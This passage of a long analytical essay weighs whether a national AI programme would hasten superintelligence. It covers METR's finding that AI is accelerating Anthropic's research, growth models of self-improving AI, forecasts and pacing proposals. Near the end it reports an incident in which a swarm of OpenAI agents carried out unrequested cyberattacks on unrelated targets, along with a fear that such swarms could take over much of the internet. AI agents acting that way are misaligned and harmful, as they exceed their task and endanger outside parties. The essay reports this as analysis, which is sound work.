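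It is certainly an acceleration, and each company chose its part of it, but most of the money isn't aimed at a singularity. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence on investor calls, and the latest count was zero for both Amazon and Google, whose executives talked about cloud customers. Amazon's data centres are mostly a bet that other businesses will keep renting them. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and much of that went to serving the public. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher, however, is a deliberate attempt to build AI that builds AI.

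Ordinary commercial competition is also part of the baseline, however much companies spend. Evidence from 2026 indicates that it can raise more money than advocates of a national programme asked for.

It is less clear whether companies can keep increasing their spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results, Chittum reports. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, they can quadruple their computing power each year only if the whole industry more than doubles its spending each year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

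If company spending instead levelled off at $1 trillion a year while chips continued to give 30% more computation per dollar each year, an extra $244 billion a year would gain up to ten months instead of less than three. To gain two years, the government would then have to add about $690 billion a year, or roughly 2% of American GDP, five times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

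## Whether AI that speeds up its own development makes a push unnecessary

The estimates so far of what a programme would gain are based on people doing the research. If AI does it instead, a company can get more research done by running more copies or training a better model, and progress could speed up without a programme. Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that this has started.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

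In August 2026 Anthropic let METR staff into the company to study how much AI was speeding up AI R&D, the research and engineering used to make better AI systems. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

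METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

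The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wrote that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's models also already get most of the questions on its benchmarks right, so their scores have less room to rise.

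Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR added to its analysis, kept up the faster pace of progress after the jump that came with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that until then, it was fair to look at the released models and see a single jump with no other change of pace. An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had suggested that Mythos might have used an unusual amount of training compute, in which case later models would fall back towards the old trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

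METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. People were still in charge of the work, and AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers of the full version might still disagree about it.

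Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. This agreement is only mild support, since both estimates come from Anthropic's data.

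Two weeks after the assessment, METR published a wider test of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's measurements. Models kept improving exponentially on some of the tasks but were weaker where the work needed judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This did not surprise Kapoor, who had run the test in which reviewers rejected papers by AI agents.

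The two sets of results are compatible, because AI can double a laboratory's pace by doing the coding, debugging and routine experiments while people decide what is worth trying. The results don't show whether AI can also make those decisions, which it would have to do to run the whole process.

### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress must take far more than twice the research labour. She arrives at a gain of roughly tenfold.

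Cotra's calculation splits effective compute into training computation and algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms, but they don't make the supply of chips grow faster. If computation and algorithms normally contribute one unit of growth each, and computation still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three units, three times as much as usual, to double the total from two to four. If algorithms normally account for two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She widens this to between two and three times, because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

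Researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments use chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. If computing grows no faster than before, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour every month. Anthropic has kept it up for some time, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up by hiring any number of people.

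The steps are sound, but the answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If computation and algorithms normally contribute equally, an AI-driven speed-up by a factor of *a* means algorithmic progress is 2*a* − 1 times as fast. If algorithmic progress rises with labour to the power *w*, labour has to increase by a factor of (2*a* − 1)^(1/*w*). The table gives this factor before Cotra's last step, with her assumption in the middle column.

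| Overall speed-up due to AI | w = 2/3 | w = 1/2 | w = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 27 |

If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.4, METR's estimate for all developers implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3. Researchers would then be getting only two to four times as much done. AI might also help in ways that don't count as labour, for example by writing code that lets the same chips run more experiments, which would also lower that estimate of researchers' output.

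If experiments matter a great deal, w is small, and AI must already have multiplied labour many times over to produce the observed speed-up. But a small w also means that the next tenfold gain in labour will achieve less. The 27 in the corner of the table is therefore a reason to expect the acceleration to be harder to continue.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, which is close to her estimate. But such reports are unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own productivity. In another survey that month, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

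Counts of output have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several economic models to the figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could do, if the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

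Experiments would settle the matter better, but they have become difficult to run. METR found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 20% longer with AI tools than without them. It then ran another experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results were unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that the tools had become useful, but it doesn't show how useful they were.

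A threefold to tenfold labour gain seems plausible for Anthropic in October 2026. Even the lower end would have surprised most specialists a few months earlier. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain very unlikely. A fourfold gain there means that staff get as much done as if they worked four hours for every hour on the clock.

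### When machines supply the effort

The effort model can show whether such gains would feed on themselves. In that model, technology A grows at the rate θ·L^λ·A^(−β), with λ for the returns to research effort L and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Let A now be the quality of AI software, and let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes

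g = c·A^(λ − β)

for some constant c. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress gets faster and faster. If β is larger, each improvement helps less than the growing difficulty hurts, and the growth rate falls towards zero. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. This is Yudkowsky's chain reaction again, with an average above or below one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case in which λ exceeds β by 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before. After 8.5 doublings, growth is ten times as fast.

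Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Nine doublings would then take about 23 months, and infinitely many would take about 25. This is the same kind of hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population. The infinity isn't literal in either case, and software on a fixed number of chips must reach some limit. The important question is how much the software improves before then, and nine doublings would already be a 512-fold improvement.

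If β exceeded λ by 0.39 instead, each doubling would take 31% longer than the last, and the ninth alone would take more than four years. A laboratory could fully automate its research and still see progress slow, though progress might remain fast by today's standards for some time.

Everything in this model therefore hangs on whether λ/β is above one. When effort and technology both grow steadily, that ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from the past. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI models rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including some by Epoch AI and Forethought:

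| Field the estimate comes from | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI models, mainly (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several fields (Forethought) | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but nearly all the ranges include one, so the data don't yet show whether progress would accelerate explosively or slow down.

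Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must learn to do the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise people become the bottleneck, however cheap AI labour gets, because more copies of an AI don't help with tasks it can't do. Using METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, he finds that they are probably meeting this condition comfortably, with a central estimate of 3.45 where anything above one is enough. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. It mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the rate of efficiency gains, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

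The second condition may not hold by such a wide margin, because Tadepalli ranks research tasks only by how long they take a person and assumes that an AI that can do a task of one length can do every shorter one. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that some tasks are hard for reasons other than length.

### The experiments still need chips

All these estimates also leave out the chips that AI researchers need for their experiments. Tadepalli counts only the chips that run the researchers, and he says plainly that his model can't rule out a bottleneck in experimental computing. People who accept the rest of the argument probably disagree most about whether such a bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion.

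If half the time it takes to improve an algorithm goes into thinking and coding, and the other half into waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace of improvement. More generally, if experiments take a fraction e of the time, the pace can increase by at most a factor of 1/e. Researchers could escape this limit if they learned to get by with fewer or smaller experiments, which depends on how well labour can substitute for computing.

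Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' labour and computing substitute for each other, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so companies should have shifted heavily towards it if the two are good substitutes. Economists express the strength of this shift as an elasticity of substitution. Extra labour can largely make up for missing computing if the elasticity is above one, but a shortage of either eventually limits progress if it is below one.

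Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion if λ exceeds β. But as models grow, testing an idea near full scale takes more computing power. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, researchers achieve nothing without experiments, and automation could produce an explosion only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

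Both numbers are weak evidence. They come from 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had so little information about how companies divided their computing that they assumed research always used a third as much as training. That assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimate of zero could be, as they put it, "badly wrong". The study is more useful for showing that two reasonable ways of describing the same companies lead to opposite conclusions.

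METR's assessment provides some newer evidence that extra labour can speed up progress without more experiments. If it couldn't, AI could hardly have caused most of a twofold acceleration while training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson (2026) makes this argument for Forethought in *Updates from METR report*, but thinks it defeats only the most extreme view of the experiment bottleneck. A milder bottleneck might cap progress at several times today's pace, and Anthropic may not have reached that cap yet. Davidson also suggests that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so that researchers would stop finding them if training runs stopped growing. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next twelve months but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

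Cotra's own assumption about experiments makes an explosion harder to reach. If progress rises with the square root of labour, a doubling of AI researchers counts for only half as much, so the ratio of λ to β has to be above two. None of the central estimates in the table is above two. Even these may be too high for this purpose, because Tadepalli's figure is calculated as if all past progress came from growth in staff, although the laboratories' computing was also growing quickly.

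However, better software might increase research labour by more than the extra copies alone would, because a smarter AI researcher wastes fewer experiments. Davidson thinks METR's findings should change people's minds most on this point, because two years of progress on the index seems to have increased research labour far more than he would have expected. If labour rises with the square of software quality, the two effects cancel and the condition is again that λ is greater than β.

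The evidence doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and thinks it could go either way. He also points out that AI research would become much faster once AI did all of it, even if the pace then levelled off. In practice, the stock of chips isn't fixed, so a loop that would otherwise fade could continue as long as companies kept adding computing power.

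### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly to METR's assessment. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Their median dates for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. A superhuman AI researcher, for which a company would give up all its human researchers, is a harder target. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029.

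In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. The group took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which is about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November. They then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher:

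| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the gains in labour that staff report | Mid-2028 |
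| Run the group's full model and keep only the cases that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them extend data from Anthropic, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect several of them. Linear and exponential extrapolations also depend on judgment improving as smoothly as benchmark scores have, which the failed evaluations give some reason to doubt.

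The last method is the most fragile. When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and the outcome seems to happen, either the model or the measurement was wrong. Keeping only the unusual cases that match the measurement makes sense if the measurement is accurate, but METR allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3. The forecast moved later when the group also required its model to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues describe their attempt to explain the model's error as highly preliminary. They released the forecasts quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.

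Lorica (2026) is less convinced. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* calls METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. At the start of 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had argued that companies were getting a temporary boost from spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable part of their computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's assessment suggests that the slowdown hadn't come by October, but the forecast also covers 2027.

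Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many are only catching up with what the laboratories had already been telling them. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. His view seems a better reading of the evidence than a firm date in 2027, because one year of fast progress, measured mainly at one company, is a short record to predict from, and small changes in an accelerating curve shift the predicted dates a great deal. Still, moving the forecast from 2027 to 2028 or 2029 doesn't leave much more time for a national programme.

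### What a state could still add

Anthropic is in a feedback loop in which its product does some of the work of improving itself. The growth rate has apparently doubled, unlike the steady progress in Kurzweil's charts. Higher spending by firms doesn't explain this alone, since METR is confident that training compute hasn't grown any faster.

But companies had to create the loop. They paid for the chips, built coding agents and gave their best models to their own researchers before anyone else, and OpenAI set dates for automating its research. They had commercial reasons for all of this, and no government had to ask. A comparison of outcomes with and without a state programme should therefore include the loop in both cases. This favours the trend account on whether a special programme is necessary, although the trend now depends far more on the decisions of a few companies than on any general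 law of technology.

The loop also reduces how much time a programme could gain. In the effort model, multiplying effort by k gains at most ln(k)/n years, where n is the rate at which effort was growing anyway. If AI has raised research labour tenfold in about a year, as Cotra's estimate would suggest, and continues to do so, a programme that doubled the labour would gain less than four months. Merging the five leading developers would give a project 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI had alone. That would be enough to run 3.5 times as many AI researchers, which would gain at most six and a half months. The government could easily lose that much time moving staff, combining incompatible software and settling who was in charge.

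A national programme would be more useful if AI labour were plentiful but computing for experiments were scarce, because progress would then depend mainly on chips. Pooling them would again save up to the eleven months calculated from OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth. So someone who doubts that software can improve itself without more hardware has a better argument for a programme than someone who expects an intelligence explosion next year. But the programme would have to use the chips for experiments. If it put them all into one enormous training run, as in Epoch AI's estimate, testing ideas near full scale would take more computing too, and researchers might not be able to run any more experiments than before.

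A state could also pool knowledge, which private spending doesn't do. Anthropic kept METR's best evidence secret because publishing it might speed up other developers, so the company evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. Its rivals presumably have secrets too. A programme that combined these secrets could give every team the best known methods at once and stop several companies from paying for the same discovery. This might help more than pooling chips, but nobody outside the companies can estimate the gain. The gain would also come only once, and pooling would put the methods a spy would most like to steal in one place.

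A government may be better able to delay the loop than to speed it up, since a few companies hold most of the relevant chips and models. If the loop fades on its own, the estimates for an ordinary race apply again.

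## What each account implies for forecasts and preparation

Someone who trusts long-run trends can forecast a singularity by extending them. Someone who thinks it takes a national programme also has to predict whether and when a government will launch one. A person who isn't sure which view is right can make a forecast under each and weight the forecasts by how likely each view is.

### Weighting the dates

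Suppose a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2030 without a programme and in 2029 with one, and there is a 20% chance of a programme. The weighted average is

0.8 × 2030 + 0.2 × 2029 = 2029.8

which is about ten weeks earlier than the date without a programme. Goertzel claimed in 2006 that a serious effort could bring the singularity forward by 29 years. With a gain that large, the same 20% chance would move the average by almost six years. Politics therefore matters a great deal to a forecaster who agrees with Goertzel, and very little to one who expects a programme to gain a year.

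Averaging dates stops working if the milestone might never arrive, because then it has no date. Weighting probabilities avoids this problem and also makes room for a deliberate slowdown. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| What happens | Chance of this | Chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 65% | 60% | 39% |
| National programme | 10% | 70% | 7% |
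| Deliberate slowdown | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 53.5% |

The total would fall by one percentage point if the programme made no difference, and rise by 7.5 points if the slowdown made no difference. Published forecasts often leave out one of these rows. For example, Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect a later date than they do.

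News of a programme could also mislead forecasters about its effect if, as Aschenbrenner expects, the state steps in because AI is already getting close. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the milestone arrives by 2030 in 80% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. The government launches a programme in half of the fast cases and a tenth of the slow ones, but the programme doesn't change when the milestone arrives. The milestone still arrives by 2030 in 70% of the cases with a programme and 41% of those without. A programme's launch is therefore a good reason to expect the milestone sooner, even if the programme does nothing to speed it up.

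### What to watch

Each view suggests different evidence to look for:

| View | What to watch | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Trends lead there | Computing power per dollar, benchmark scores | Progress stops for years while companies keep spending |
| It takes a programme | Government budgets, pooled chips | Companies fully automate AI research by themselves |
| Neither leads there soon | AI use and productivity across the economy | Physical technology starts improving many times faster |
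| AI speeds up AI | Measured speed-up of AI research | The speed-up shrinks as AI does more of the work |

The test in the third row comes from Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She asks how much progress fields like batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI did all the scientists' intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace. This test avoids arguments over what counts as superintelligence.

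Lifland and colleagues previously used METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete to predict when an automated coder would arrive. In August they explained that nobody knows what task length would let a company replace its engineers, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the speed-up factor, so that no help counts as zero, and extend the trend in the result. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5, and two doublings raise it to 2, or three times normal speed.

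The strongest signs of a national programme would be an appropriation far larger than anything in the Genesis Mission, orders that give one project first claim on chips, or rival companies merging their training clusters. These signs are hard to see from outside. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that independent auditors check the figures. These reports would help forecasters whatever view they hold, because they would show a research push building before its results appeared on any benchmark.

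### If the warning is long

If progress toward a singularity is visible and takes decades, people have time to retrain workers, rewrite laws and make important systems harder to break. A paper from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, fits this picture. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticizes national security officials who see competition with China as a sprint to AGI, and describes it as a marathon in which countries try to spread AI through their economies. Another RAND paper recommends investing in resilience, the ability to withstand AI-caused disruption and recover from it. It focuses more on how people deploy models than on how developers build them.

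This is sensible advice on almost any view, but there might not be much warning even if the trend account is right. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. If they're wrong about the delay, they will have prepared for the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a software loop that speeds up, the first four doublings take nearly seventeen months and the next five take just over six. Someone who waited to prepare until software was sixteen times better would have used up most of the time but seen very little of the improvement.

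Some preparation therefore has to happen before anyone knows how fast the change will be. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND ran about severe economic disruption from AI. The players considered what leaders would need when public trust, economic stability and control of the technology might all collapse. Much of this preparation, such as deciding in advance who would have authority to do what, costs little and would also help in an ordinary recession or cyberattack.

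### Rivalry and sabotage

The first sign of a deliberate programme might be a line in a budget, or there might be no public sign at all. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing about fission, and guessed that they were working on an atomic bomb. Citizens of a country running a secret programme might know no more about it than rival countries do, which would make it hard for them to object to how their government uses the results.

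People who believe in a race may also want to act quickly and skip the usual checks. RAND runs exercises in which participants play out an AI crisis with a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an earlier report on a scenario called "Two Moonshots", found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage urged aggressive responses that bypassed normal government process. In a real crisis, officials might be more careful, but they might also be under more pressure.

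The best-known argument about rivalry comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and hacking and go as far as physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. They think this is already the default situation, and want to combine this deterrence with controls that keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and efforts to make the country more competitive. They call a moratorium on AI development "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

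If they're right, a crash programme could slow down the country that runs it. Suppose a programme gains a year if rivals leave it alone, but a successful attack puts it two years behind where ordinary competition would have been. If the chance of such an attack is q, the expected gain in years is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 2 = 1 − 3q

and the programme loses time on average once q is above one third. Putting all the chips in one place would also give attackers the easiest target.

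Deterrence depends on a rival knowing when to strike, though, and software improvements leave few traces. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing a better model. If AI research speeds itself up inside companies, as METR's assessment suggests it has begun to, a rival might miss the moment or attack an ordinary commercial site by mistake. It might also see no difference between a national programme and a company about to get the same result.

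*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* grants that the sabotage argument started a necessary debate, but opposes having great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. That seems the better goal, but it doesn't refute Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction, because governments might sabotage one another's projects even if everyone would be better off without it.

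### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might fight to stop it. The race would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI, since both sides would be rushing. And whoever controlled such an advantage could use it at home, which would endanger democracy.

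Their disagreement with the racers is partly about what kind of game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In what they call a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other holds back too, and races only because it fears that the other will. Suppose a country's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
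|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when p is above two thirds, so inspections that raise each side's confidence from, say, 50% to 80% would be enough to end the race. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better however much the country trusted its rival.

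Whether to race depends on that one payoff. Winning might well be worth more than 4 if it means control of a safe superintelligence, but it is worth much less if the winner would probably lose control of the AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes several games between countries racing to AGI and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create the conditions for cooperation once they accumulate. So someone who is sure that safety will be easy has a consistent reason to race, but someone who thinks it will be hard doesn't.

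Supporters of a national programme have replies to this. Aschenbrenner thinks that China will try to build or steal superintelligence whatever the United States does, and that the lead he wants for safety work would also let the United States offer China a deal from a position of strength. A single project might also end the race among American companies, none of which can now stop for long. This last point is a good one, because a merged project could slow down without losing customers to an American rival. But a government could get the same benefit by setting rules for all the companies, without concentrating so much power.

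The United States may also have a comfortable lead already. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates for Forethought that the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that also gives the United States a larger research workforce than China's. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs apart. By Epoch AI's figures, if the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has a ninth as much, China has about 8%, which is less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. A Chinese crash programme would therefore compete seriously with the leading American companies, but it probably wouldn't leave them far behind unless export controls on chips failed.

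### Keeping options open

In 2026 RAND published a strategy called Freedom of Action for a government that doesn't know which of these views is right. Clark (2026) summarizes it in *Import AI 473*, though he co-founded Anthropic and so isn't a neutral reader. RAND recommends that the United States spend money now so it can change course later. The government would invest in AI safety, prepare society for disruption, learn to track advanced AI systems at home and abroad, and develop technology for verifying international agreements. It would also update its security institutions and write emergency plans.

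RAND compares seven strategies, ranging from Acceleration, in which the government leaves safety to markets and competition, to Continuity of Society, in which the country builds hardened settlements so that some people survive. In Dominance, the United States leads and suppresses everyone else's AI. The other four are a joint project with China, voluntary coordination, a verified worldwide halt, and stopping at home while using force if necessary to stop foreign programmes.

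The choice depends on five things nobody knows: how close AI is to being too dangerous, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme. If danger is close, RAND would favour buying time. If it isn't, or if people are in greater danger without advanced AI, the case for speed gets stronger.

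This is good advice for a government that is unsure, and most of it costs far less than an Apollo-sized programme. But waiting too long rules out some options. A cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so a government that wants the option of a hardware push in 2031 has to decide almost now. The technology to check compliance with a treaty must exist before anyone will sign one. And if a country prepares for both dominance and restraint, its rivals may believe only in the preparations for dominance. Clark thinks current American policy looks mostly like Acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

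RAND has also published a narrower plan. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to get the country through the transition without a strategic disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would do this partly by making its AI systems more resilient and partly by learning to counter new AI-based weapons. The plan has the advantage of needing no forecast of the date, but it offers little if the main danger is that developers lose control of their own systems.

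### Slowing down as the deliberate choice

By mid-2026, many people at AI companies had come to think that very rapid progress would happen anyway and that slowing it would take deliberate effort. They use the word "pacing" for holding back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

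The statement's signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Vinge described the same pressure in 1993 and concluded that nobody could hold the technology back. The signatories are more hopeful, though they admit that the tools don't exist.

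Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6–12 months a swarm with similar goals and greater abilities could take over much of the internet.

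He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Current models show many of the problems researchers need to study. He believes even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by agreed limits among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

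*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and provide for pacing in general. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first.

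The most concrete proposal, the speed limit, would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment and that no incident had forced the decision.

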